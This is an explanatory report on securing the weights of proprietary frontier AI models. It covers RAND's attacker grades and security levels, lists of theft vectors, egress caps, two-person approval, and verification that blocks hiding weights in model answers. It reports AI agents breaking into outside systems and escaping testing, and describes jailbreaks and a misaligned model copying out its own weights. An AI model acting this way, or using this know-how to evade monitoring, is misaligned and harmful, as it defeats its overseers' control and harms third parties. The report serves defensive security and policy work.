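# Commercial incentives and the control of proprietary frontier AI

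## What a company controls when it keeps a model proprietary

A few companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sell access to their leading models over the internet but don't let customers download them. Such models are called proprietary, or closed-weight. Other developers, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China, publish open-weight models, which anyone may download, run and change. Some companies do both. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025 but kept its strongest ones closed.

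A company that keeps its model closed can charge for every use and refuse uses it considers dangerous. Whether it can still refuse them as models become very capable, and whether pursuing revenue strengthens or weakens that ability, depends on what the company controls and how it can lose that control.

### Weights, training and inference

The company holds a set of files containing the model's weights. A neural network passes data through layers of simple processing units, and a weight is a number that sets the strength of one connection between two units. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, puts the number of weights in the largest models of the time at hundreds of billions to a few trillion.

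Developers produce these numbers by training the network rather than writing them by hand. The network processes an example, an algorithm measures the error in its output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and the cycle repeats over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research for policymakers, this first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In a second stage, post-training, developers reward the answers they want and penalise the others, which is also how they teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

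Inference, the use of the finished weights to answer a request, costs far less than training. This makes the weights worth stealing, because whoever has them gets the result of the training and pays only for the chips to run the model.

The product a customer sees contains more than the weights. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content screening. The screening is separate software that runs around the model, so a thief who takes the weights does not get it.

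### The path of one request

Suppose a programmer asks a hosted model to look for security flaws in some code. The request arrives through a chat page or an API, which lets other programs send requests. The service checks a password or an API key, a secret string that identifies an account, but it cannot verify who is sending the request. Anyone who steals, borrows or buys a working key can therefore pass as the customer.

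The encrypted request then travels to a data centre that often belongs to a third party. Pattern Labs and Anthropic name three parties to a typical computation: the model owner, the user, and the service provider, which is usually a cloud company such as Amazon or Google. In one design the provider decrypts the request on arrival and can read it, while in another the request stays encrypted until it reaches a sealed area of the hardware. The model developer Cohere, in its *Security Model* documentation, describes the infrastructure provider as highly privileged because, without such sealing, it can read anything in the machine's memory.

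Before the model answers, separate models called classifiers screen the request and can block it. Others may screen the answer before the user sees it. Users can try to get past the classifiers by changing how they word a request, a practice known as jailbreaking. Assessments of how often this works differ. In 2026, Anthropic judged that its own cybersecurity safeguards on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break. A few months earlier, Bengio and colleagues looked across developers and found that attackers still succeeded at a high rate. A company can also leave classifiers off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the bioweapon classifiers were not running on platforms where hired workers rated the models' answers.

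The request then reaches the servers that hold the model's weights. The weights are encrypted in storage, and a key management system releases the decryption key to the program that runs the model. The program has to decrypt the weights because inference uses their actual values. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic considered them too immature for models of this size, so the weights of every running copy of a proprietary model are readable somewhere.

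Only a few people, all with powerful access, could interfere at this point. The programmer who sent the request has no access to the file. An attacker who takes over the model owner's administrator account at the cloud company can find the encrypted files, change the policy that controls who may use the key, and decrypt the weights. An attacker who gets into the build environment, the machines on which engineers assemble the inference program, can add code that leaks the weights once the program has decrypted them. The cloud company's staff may also have access, unless the hardware prevents it.

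The model returns an answer, which the programmer may keep. If the model works as an agent, meaning it has tools such as a browser or a command line, its output also includes commands that other software carries out. What those commands can affect depends on whoever set up the environment and on whether they set it up correctly.

### Weights, use and conduct

A company that keeps a model proprietary controls its weights (who can read or copy the file), its use (who may send requests, and for what) and its conduct (what the running model can do to other systems). The word "access" tends to obscure the differences between these kinds of control, and one can fail without the others.

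A company's other controls depend on its control of the weights. If it runs the model itself, it can monitor use, close accounts and tighten safeguards. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that in 2026 Anthropic discovered people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, banned and reported the accounts, and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. A company can't do this when other people run the model on their own hardware, where they can also alter the weights until the model stops refusing requests. Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 entries under "abliterated", the usual word for models altered in this way. The figure counts search results and doesn't measure how dangerous the models are, but it shows that removing refusals from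 open-weight models has become routine.

Holding the weights does not guarantee control over how people use the model or how it behaves. A company may keep the weights secure and still serve someone it should not, or run a model that breaks into someone else's computers.

Tight control over use can also hinder defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Claude's safeguards misclassified Hugging Face's investigation as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a letter that month that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. The Hugging Face episode supports the companies on the narrow point that safeguards can block defenders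 along with attackers. A better classifier or a list of vetted defenders would address that problem without releasing any weights.

### Four ways to lose control, and what a company can undo

Whether a company can undo a loss depends mostly on whether the model still runs on machines that the company commands.

If someone copies the weights, the company cannot control that copy, even if it repairs the breach. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting platforms can delete published weights, which hinders casual users, but anyone who has stored a copy can still run it or post it again. The same is true of stolen weights. The developer also cannot push a safety fix to a stored copy. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, a stolen model will lose its lead over freely available models within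 about a year, which limits the commercial damage, but it could still be used to cause the same harm as on the day it was stolen.

Unauthorised use of a hosted model is much easier to stop, because every request passes through the company's servers and revoking a key ends the access at once. But the company has to notice the misuse first, and it cannot take back answers the model has already given. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (April 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that members of a private online forum had been using Mythos, which Anthropic had released only to selected testers because of its hacking abilities. The Next Web describes contractors who exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used Mythos Preview and other models outside their assigned work. This route stayed open for several weeks, and Anthropic confirmed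 the access after a tip from outside.

Outsiders can also copy a model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. American security agencies accused six China-based firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A developer can stop further collection by closing the accounts involved, but it cannot remove abilities already trained into the copying firm's model, because that firm controls the weights.

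Finally, the model itself may act outside the bounds assigned to it. One example is the intrusion at Hugging Face, which *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as an escape from internal testing. Anthropic, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Its testers had deliberately switched off the cyber safeguards, and a misconfigured environment at an outside firm let the models reach the internet. A developer can halt a model that runs on its own servers, but this does not undo the intrusion, and the third party affected has to find and repair the damage. If a model ever copied its own weights to a machine elsewhere, halting the original would not stop the copy, and the developer would lose control of it as permanently as if the weights had been stolen.

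### Two early leaks

Weights have already escaped their makers at least twice, both times after the maker had handed the files to outsiders.

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights. It did not release them to the general public but sent the files to researchers it approved case by case. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI gave outsiders only an interface or an API, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Meta gave out the files themselves, so its control depended on an application form and a licence. In early March someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and copies spread by torrent, which lets downloaders share a file with one another without a central server that could be shut down. Meta conceded that some people had tried to circumvent the approval process but defended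 its release strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the model was now in "the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the public yet open to any malicious actor who looked for it.

It is less certain who leaked LLaMA than later retellings suggest. CyberScoop names no one. Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaked copy contained an identifier meant for tracing leakers, which would point to an approved recipient, but that is too little evidence for a firm conclusion. The magazine also found that the torrent was still available days later.

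In the second case, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model on Hugging Face around 28 January 2024, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that the model was his company's and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer. The copy was watermarked and quantised, meaning that someone had reduced the precision of its weights so that it would run on weaker computers. Mensch called it an old model that Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2. Even so, The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that it equalled or beat Mixtral, the strongest model that Mistral had published, in most early tests. Mensch did not ask for the copy's removal, but left a comment suggesting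 that the poster might consider attribution.

In the Mistral case, and probably in Meta's, the person who leaked the model had received it lawfully. Such a leak breaks a licence or a contract. A thief has to get past the security of the systems that hold the weights, whether he is an outside hacker or an employee who carries out a file he was only allowed to work with. A company can prevent almost all leaks by recipients if it sells access to the model's answers and never ships the file, as the leading closed developers do with most customers. To prevent theft, it needs security, which the research institute RAND grades on a five-level scale. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The two leaks are therefore poor evidence of how well a data centre protects model weights. They are more useful as evidence of what happens after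 a file gets out, when a marker inside it may reveal who passed it on but does not help the company recover it.

### What "very capable" and "superhuman" mean

Mistral could joke about its loss because the model was old. The same loss would be serious if the model could help whoever held it break into power grids or design a pathogen, so anyone judging a company's control over a model has to state what the model can do, and in which field.

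General labels hide how uneven the abilities of AI models are. Bengio and colleagues call these abilities "jagged", noting that in 2025 some systems solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, while leading systems still failed at counting objects in a picture or recovering from basic errors in a long piece of work. A model is very capable in a field if it can do the work of skilled professionals there, and superhuman if it outperforms the best of them. It may be superhuman at finding software flaws but mediocre at running a long operation without being noticed, and an escape would require both skills.

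Fields also differ in how they affect control. Expertise in biology makes a stolen model more dangerous, while expertise in hacking also makes the model easier to steal, since the flaws it finds may be in the systems that guard its weights. Expertise in cryptography is similar. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (The Free Press Journal, December 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that, according to US officials, OpenAI and Anthropic had both developed software able to break certain encryption standards used for financial systems and sensitive government information. The article does not name the standards, so it is unclear whether they include the encryption that protects stored weights.

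## The RAND security levels and the standards built on them

Before a company can decide how to protect its weights, it has to decide whom it is protecting them from. Security that stops an amateur won't stop an intelligence service, and the stronger measures that might do so slow down everyone who works with the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts the possible thieves into five grades and sets out the security that would probably defeat each one. Later standards for protecting frontier models use the same scale.

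### Five grades of attacker

RAND calls the grades operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and defines each by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Two years later, another RAND team reprinted the definitions unchanged in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

| Grade | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
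| OC1 | Amateur | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC2 | Professional opportunist | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | Up to $1 million; far less for an insider | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider has access |
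| OC4 | Leading cyber institution, standard operation | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications |
| OC5 | Top cyber institution, top-priority operation | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure built over decades, with the same state powers |

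The grades describe operations, so the same country can appear in two of them. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. A developer's exposure therefore depends on how badly states want its model, which is likely to increase with the model's capabilities.

OC3 puts a disgruntled senior researcher in the same category as a criminal gang, because RAND judged that a robust defence against either takes a similar investment. But the measures overlap only partly, so a company could be well defended against outside criminals and badly defended against its own staff, and a single security level would not show the difference.

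### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

RAND then listed 38 attack vectors in nine categories. An attack vector is a method that brings a thief closer to the weights. Fifteen involve ordinary hacking. An attacker can run unauthorised code by exploiting a software flaw, obtain an employee's credentials, undermine the access control system, or bypass it, for example by finding a less protected copy of the weights. Five more are specific to AI, such as planting malicious code in machine-learning software or distilling the model.

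The other 18 go beyond conventional hacking. Some use wiretaps or side channels (signals such as the electromagnetic emissions of a working machine) to get at data or networks that are hard to reach. The physical attacks range from a doctored portable device to an armed break-in or a military takeover. Attackers can also compromise a supplier or use human intelligence, such as bribery, extortion, or a spy who applies for a job.

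For each attack vector, RAND looked for a real case of its use against any digital system. If it found none, it kept the vector if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several testified to cases that had never become public. The list therefore covers more than recorded attacks on AI companies, and the vast majority of the methods have worked against some digital system.

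To estimate which attackers could carry out which attacks, RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts (31 according to the report's conclusion). The experts scored the attack vectors from 1 to 5 for each grade of attacker. Each score covers a 20-point range in the chance of success, from 1 (up to 20 per cent) to 5 (more than 80 per cent).

These percentages apply only to a single operation by the most capable kind of attacker in the grade against an average technology company with just the most common defences. If a vector targets a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, RAND assumes that the company has that defence. An attack counts as a success if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even if he needs further steps to get them out.

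### One weakness, five attackers

The machine-learning stack is the software between the chips and the finished model, including the libraries that do the arithmetic and the programs that serve requests. One of RAND's attack vectors is finding and exploiting an existing vulnerability in this software.

An amateur with a few days and $1,000 scores 1, meaning a chance of success under 20 per cent. A lone professional with several weeks scores 2 (20 to 40 per cent). A ten-person criminal group and a standard state operation both score 4 (60 to 80 per cent). Only a top-priority state operation scores 5 (above 80 per cent).

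The scores rise most between the lone professional and the organised group. Against a weakly defended company, a team with several months already has most of the skill it needs, so the state's extra staff and money add little. The organised group and the standard state operation may still differ substantially, since each score covers a range of 20 percentage points.

RAND used the scores to decide where each defence belongs. As a starting rule, it introduces a defence at the lowest security level whose matching attacker scores above 1. Defences against flaws in the machine-learning stack therefore start at level 2. An armed break-in scores 1 for OC1 to OC3, 2 for OC4 and 4 for OC5, so a company need not plan for one below level 4. RAND counts eight attack vectors that are infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for a state, although the scores in its table give nine.

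A low score can still mean a high risk if many people try, and RAND gives the same warning about repeated attacks. If each amateur attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, because one software update can defeat everyone who relies on the same flaw.

### How good the estimates are

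All these numbers come from expert judgement. RAND describes them as a "center of mass" of opinion, not as averages, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of scores. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. RAND overruled an expert who called an attack infeasible when documented cases showed otherwise. Of the 32 people interviewed, 14 were senior staff at frontier AI companies. They know the systems best, but they also had an interest in how strict the security levels would be.

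The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and the three weaker grades of attacker. They disagreed far more about physical attacks, supply chains, human intelligence and what states can do, which matter most for a very capable model. RAND gives reasons to think its scores for states are too low. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top state operations they knew of had never become public. That is plausible, but outsiders can't check it.

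The scores are also dated. RAND marked seven vectors as liable to change very quickly, namely the five specific to AI, social engineering (deceiving staff) and password cracking. It did not mark the discovery of an individual zero-day (a flaw unknown to the software's maker), at which it gave an amateur less than a 20 per cent chance of success. An amateur who can now use a model as good at hacking as Mythos still belongs to OC1 by definition, because he still has only a few days and $1,000, but he may achieve what RAND expected only of OC2 or OC3. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which proposes a national programme, Nevo, one of the researchers behind the 2024 framework, also expects AI to strengthen attackers with few resources.

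### What the five security levels require

Security levels SL1 to SL5 correspond to the five attacker grades, OC1 to OC5. A system at SL3, for example, "can likely thwart" the attackers in OC3. RAND words its claims more cautiously for the highest levels. An SL4 system likely stops most standard state operations, while at SL5 someone "could plausibly" claim that the system stops most top-priority ones. RAND also compiled a benchmark for each level, which lists the measures it considers the minimum and includes all those from the levels below.

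SL1 is mostly what a firm gets by using a modern cloud provider and turning on standard protections such as multifactor authentication. RAND considers it inadequate against all but the most trivial attackers. At SL2, the company keeps weights only on servers (never on laptops), tracks the copies, and pays outsiders to review its security. SL2 doesn't address insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

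From SL3 upwards, the defender has to assume that the attacker already has an unexpected advantage, such as a job at the company or a zero-day. Staff can use the weights only through restricted software, more than one person must approve sensitive actions, and two independent layers of security protect the weights, so one flaw is not enough to expose them.

At SL4, the company stops trusting ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at critical points. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the weight storage, and the number of independent security layers rises from two to four. The company also vets investors and gives its security team the authority to refuse compromises on security. RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience considerably more than the lower levels do.

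SL5 calls for eight independent layers of security and protection equivalent to the American rules for Top Secret information. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from the national security community. The weights sit on a network with no outside connection, except for copies in production use. That exception is a serious problem because a commercial model has to answer customers over the internet, and RAND did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. It called for new hardware modules that would let a company serve a model without exposing the weights.

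At these upper levels, the experts disagreed on basic questions. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They agreed more on which measures to include than on which ones contribute most to security, so it is hard to judge the security of a company that has adopted, say, three-quarters of a list.

### A benchmark is not a certificate

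A security level can mean either the attackers that a system can stop or the list of measures that should be enough to stop them. A company may complete the list and still be vulnerable to those attackers, or stop them by other means. RAND's scores assume a target at SL1, so they don't show whether completing the list for a higher level is enough. RAND publishes no estimate of the chance that an OC3 group would fail against a company with every SL3 measure in place. The claim that it would "likely" fail is based on the experts' general view of the measures as a whole.

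RAND warned against using the lists as law. It described them as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and intended them to inform, not replace, a security team's decisions. In a separate study of sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, RAND identified four foundations of a working compliance regime: leadership and institutional capacity, security requirements, verification, and enforcement. The 2024 benchmarks contain a draft of the security requirements but don't provide the other three. A company's announcement that it has reached a level therefore means little until someone states which measures the company adopted and who checked them.

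The levels also cover only the theft or imitation of weights, not how well a company controls its customers or contains its own agents. RAND's analysis of state attackers mostly assumes a foreign government working in secret. A company would be harder to protect at any level if its own government were willing to use force or legal power against it.

### The measures RAND put first

In a press release accompanying the framework, RAND (2024) listed the measures frontier developers should adopt first. None was in wide use at the time, and all were feasible within a year. Each makes a different set of attacks harder.

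Keeping only a few copies of the weights, in central and closely monitored systems, helps protect against thieves who look for a forgotten copy instead of attacking the guarded server. RAND estimated that a criminal group would have a 40 to 60 per cent chance of succeeding this way, and a standard state operation more than 80 per cent. The other measures also depend on central storage, since a company cannot monitor a file it has lost track of. Mistral's model leaked from a copy held by a customer, which security at Mistral's own data centre could not have protected.

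Giving fewer people access leaves an attacker with fewer employees to bribe, extort or deceive. In RAND's table, bribery and extortion each give an OC3 attacker a 60 to 80 per cent chance of success. Some experts insisted on limiting access to a number of people in the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

Hardened interfaces ease that dispute. An engineer who tests the model needs its answers and perhaps some internal measurements, but rarely needs to read the whole weights file. If the only software that can access the weights has no function for copying them, neither a dishonest engineer nor a hacker with the engineer's stolen login can simply download them. They would first have to find a flaw in that software, which is why RAND wants it small and simple.

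Insider-threat programmes, which include screening and monitoring staff, deal with people who pass every technical check because the company has given them access, such as disgruntled employees and planted job candidates. RAND considered planting a candidate out of reach for criminals but gave it a more than 80 per cent chance in a top-priority state operation.

Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights in a sealed area of the hardware that neither a cloud administrator nor an intruder who controls the operating system can read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported it as a next step, though it was not ready for production in mid-2024.

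In red-teaming, a company hires skilled outsiders to try to steal the weights. This does not block attacks by itself, but the testers may find a wrong setting or a forgotten account before a thief does. RAND estimated that even an amateur would have a 20 to 40 per cent chance of exploiting such a configuration error. RAND's list also includes defence in depth, which adds independent layers of security to protect against flaws that nobody has found.

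Spending heavily on one security measure doesn't make up for neglecting another. A bribed engineer could steal model weights even if the software had no flaws, and having loyal staff doesn't prevent an attack through a zero-day vulnerability.

### From a benchmark to a list of controls

Many entries in the 2024 benchmarks are only a few words long, such as "insider threat program" or "two independent security layers", so two companies can read them very differently. In August 2026 RAND published a more detailed proposal for the third level, *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*. It contains 262 controls, each a specific safeguard or procedure, to protect weights against organised crime and insiders. RAND adapted them from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of such controls issued by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

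The controls cover 31 attack vectors that RAND rates as highly feasible, and RAND designed them so that a company can introduce them in stages over six to 12 months. RAND borrows from the NIST catalogue, so security teams and auditors already know the terms, and they can ask about individual controls where the original benchmark offered only a heading. The controls are still a proposal. Because RAND expects them to take months to introduce, a developer that waits until a new model proves dangerous would have to run it for months below the security level it needs.

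### Why SL5 takes years

The delay is much longer for the fifth level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) also adapts the NIST catalogue, and is meant to make it possible to protect against the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. Its first revision has only 43 controls, in ten families, because it concentrates on facilities, hardware and workforce, which a company has to plan years ahead.

The standard grew out of a project at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the best current practice at frontier developers falls short of SL5. The group wants American developers to be able to activate SL5 within three to six months of deciding to, which is possible only if they finish the slow work beforehand.

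According to *Security Architecture*, a part of the standard, SL5 sites follow a selection of the requirements in ICD 705, the American directive for rooms that hold classified intelligence. The designers divide a site into Red Zones, where equipment may store or process protected information, and Black Zones, which have no network path to it. They also have to keep electromagnetic emissions from leaking out. Existing data-centre standards rarely require enough protection against such leaks outside classified settings, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*. A company may have to rebuild much of a finished hall to add shielding.

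*Open Questions* leaves open whether accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models, will meet SL5's hardware requirements in time. It also leaves open whether any long-distance network link can withstand an attack by a top state, even with several encryption devices in a row. If none can, staff would have to carry large transfers between sites on physical media, which would make it very hard to train one model across several data centres. A company therefore needs the answer before it chooses its sites.

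Finding staff and suppliers also takes time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect similar demands at the highest level of protection for research secrets, including specialised construction, formal accreditation, staff with security clearances and separate purchasing channels. Some of these can take years to put in place and may depend on the government.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a narrower design, an isolated centre for running models that uses data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. RAND believes that organisations can build it today with proven technology. But the centre would have limited connectivity, fixed software and little physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Commercial developers constantly change their software and serve large numbers of customers online. They would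 have to give up much of that to use such a centre. The SL5 team is working on the broader problem by building prototypes of mock data centres in coordination with frontier developers, according to a profile of its head, Lisa Thiergart, published by the research programme MATS.

The SL5 standard also protects more than RAND's 2024 framework did. *Threat Model*, another part of the standard, covers research software, the data that goes into a model and the answers that come out, and includes sabotage as well as theft. It counts a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, as an insider that might try to copy its own weights out. Many defences against states would also hinder such a model, but the first revision contains no measures specifically for it.

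### Why know-how is harder to lock up

A company can protect its weights perfectly and still lose the knowledge of how to make them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this knowledge algorithmic insights, meaning techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved about every eight months the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance.

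Weights are one large digital object, so a company can confine them to a few servers and let staff use them without reading them. An insight is harder to confine because it may exist in code, a slide deck, a chat message and the memory of everyone who worked on it, and the people who apply it usually have to understand it. Some of the most valuable insights are also short. Experts at the team's workshop said that a concept as important as attention, the central mechanism of the transformer design used in modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

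The researchers found 44 ways to obtain insights. Most are also on the list for weights, but six are new, including questioning a former employee, drawing a researcher into conversation and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Limiting how fast data can leave a building does not prevent these. Experts rated several attacks as feasible even for amateurs, because they depend more on the defender's carelessness than on the attacker's skill.

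The main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing the research so that no one person knows all of it. The team defines five insight security levels, which match the same five grades of attacker and add to the measures for protecting weights. At the second level, teams informally share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it. The third adds formal compartments and access lists, and the fourth separates compartments by encryption so that a planted employee can reach only one. At the fifth, nobody may work across the most sensitive compartments, and the company restricts travel and may house staff on site.

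These rules disrupt research more than most protections for weights do, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. A company that keeps those ideas apart may lose some of the lead it is trying to protect. The experts mostly agreed that the rules improve security and disrupt research, but disagreed about when the security benefit outweighs the disruption.

Whether weights or training methods need more protection depends partly on the likely thief. A criminal group could use stolen weights at once, but it would need chips, data and engineers to make much direct use of a stolen training method, though it could sell the method to someone who has them. For a rival company or a state that has these resources, the method may be worth more than the weights, because it can improve every model they train afterwards. The team therefore allows a company to set different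 levels for each, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for training methods. But weights can reveal some of the methods used to train them, so a company that wants to keep its methods secret has to protect the weights too.

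## Keeping the weights inside the data centre

Even a company that keeps its weights on a few guarded servers has to connect those servers to its customers. An intruder who has reached the weights can try to send them out with the data that leaves the servers all day. The defender's main advantage is the size of the file. Unlike a password, which fits in a single message, the weights of a large model can take hours or months to send, depending on how much data the company lets out.

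### Capping what leaves

An egress limit caps how much data may leave a protected system in a given time. Equipment at the edge of the network counts the outgoing data and holds back anything above the cap. The equipment doesn't have to recognise stolen weights, so disguising them doesn't help a thief get past the limit. Anthropic already uses egress limits, and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) recommends them as one of several defences.

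A cap on the rate at which data can leave the data centre can lengthen the time needed to send out a model's weights. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte. The file is then 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Sending it would take about 93 days at 1 megabit (a million bits) a second, or about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second.

The company has to set the cap high enough to let its customers' answers through. Language models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. If the service sends out 100 billion tokens a day at about 4 bytes each, any cap below 0.4 terabytes a day would cut off paying customers. The table shows how the lowest workable cap changes with sales, and how long an intruder would take to send out the 1-terabyte file if they could use the whole cap.

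| Tokens sold per day (illustrative) | Legitimate text per day | Average rate | Time to send 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 0.04 terabytes | 3.7 megabits a second | 25 days |
| 100 billion | 0.4 terabytes | 37 megabits a second | 2.5 days |
| 1 trillion | 4 terabytes | 370 megabits a second | 6 hours |

The more a company sells, the higher its cap on data leaving the data centre must be, while the file containing the weights stays the same size. The cap has to be higher still to handle demand at peak hours. But an intruder could probably use only part of the allowance, because customers would complain if their answers stopped arriving.

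The cap on outgoing data has to be much higher still if customers also receive pictures, sound and video. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate that a customer who generates ten pages of text a day receives 240,000 bits. One image a day raises this to about 12 million bits, half an hour of speech to about 243 million, and half an hour of video to 9.2 billion, more than 38,000 times the text alone. They suggest physically separating the servers that run the language model from those that assemble the final pictures, sound and video, so that only the language model's output has to leave the servers it runs on.

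A company can also divide its customers among several sites. In the example with 100 billion tokens, ten data centres that each serve a tenth of the customers could each cap their output at 0.04 terabytes a day, and stealing the weights through any one of them would take 25 days. But the company would have ten copies of the weights to guard, and an intruder who got into all ten sites would again need only two and a half days.

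Delay is useful only if someone notices the theft in the meantime. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance *p* of detection each day, so the chance that a theft lasting *T* days goes unnoticed is (1 − *p*)ᵀ. At their estimate of 0.1 per cent a day, a 93-day theft has a 91 per cent chance of succeeding. If the company improves its monitoring until *p* is 1 per cent, that chance drops to 39 per cent. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the formula leaves out the likelihood that a faster transfer is easier to spot, but it shows why a cap achieves little without good monitoring.

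An egress limit also covers only the connections where the company has installed it. It does not stop an employee who carries out a storage drive, or a thief who finds a backup on a less protected system.

### Requiring a second person

A company sometimes has a good reason to exceed its cap, for example to move a new model to another data centre. An employee who can authorise that alone can also authorise a theft. Under two-party approval, the system carries out a request to copy the weights, change the software that handles them or raise the cap only after a second authorised person approves it. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes such a rule.

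The main drawback of the two-person rule is the time it takes. Someone has to be available to approve an urgent repair at night, and has to understand the request well enough to judge it. If requests come in constantly, reviewers may start approving them without reading them. The rule also fails if the two employees conspire, if a hacker takes over both accounts, or if a software flaw lets an intruder bypass the approval system. It is therefore likely to work best when sensitive requests are rare and the two people belong to different teams.

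### Checking that the model wrote the answer

An intruder who controls the server that runs the model can send data out without permission by hiding it in the model's answers, a practice known as steganography. Filters that look for strange text help only against crude attempts. Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, propose a stricter test that checks whether each answer is the one the model should have produced. They assume the intruder controls everything the server sends and has an outside partner who can submit any request.

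At each step in generating text, a language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software uses a random number to pick one. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so a second computer with the same weights, request and seed should pick the same tokens. For the test, a gateway logs every request, answer and seed, and an isolated verification server repeats the calculation for a random sample of the answers.

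The two calculations don't always agree. Computers round numbers, so adding the same figures in a different order can give slightly different totals and change the choice between two almost equally likely tokens. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed, and found that about 95 per cent of the points in the resulting texts had only one continuation. The figure was 99.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, which they ran on their own machines. The verification server therefore estimates how likely an honest server would have been to pick each token, given the seed and a normal amount of rounding error, and flags tokens whose likelihood falls below a threshold.

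This limits how much an intruder can hide, whatever technique he uses. He can hide nothing at a position where only one token would pass the check. Where two would pass, his choice between them conveys at most one bit, and where *k* would pass, it conveys at most log₂ *k* bits. Adding these limits over all positions gives the most information he could send out without triggering a flag. Without a check, he could choose from the whole vocabulary, which gives about 16 bits per token.

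The team measured this limit by running 500 prompts from real chats on four open-weight models with about 3 to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an intruder could use less than 0.5 per cent of the text's capacity, which would make a theft take at least 200 times as long. In the illustrative service with 100 billion tokens a day, it would take at least 500 days instead of two and a half. By then, open-weight models might well have caught up with the stolen one.

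Checking an answer takes much less computing time than generating it, because the verification server has the whole text and can process every position in a single pass. The server also needs to check only a sample of messages. If an intruder has altered 1 per cent of messages, a random sample of 460 has a 99 per cent chance of containing at least one altered message.

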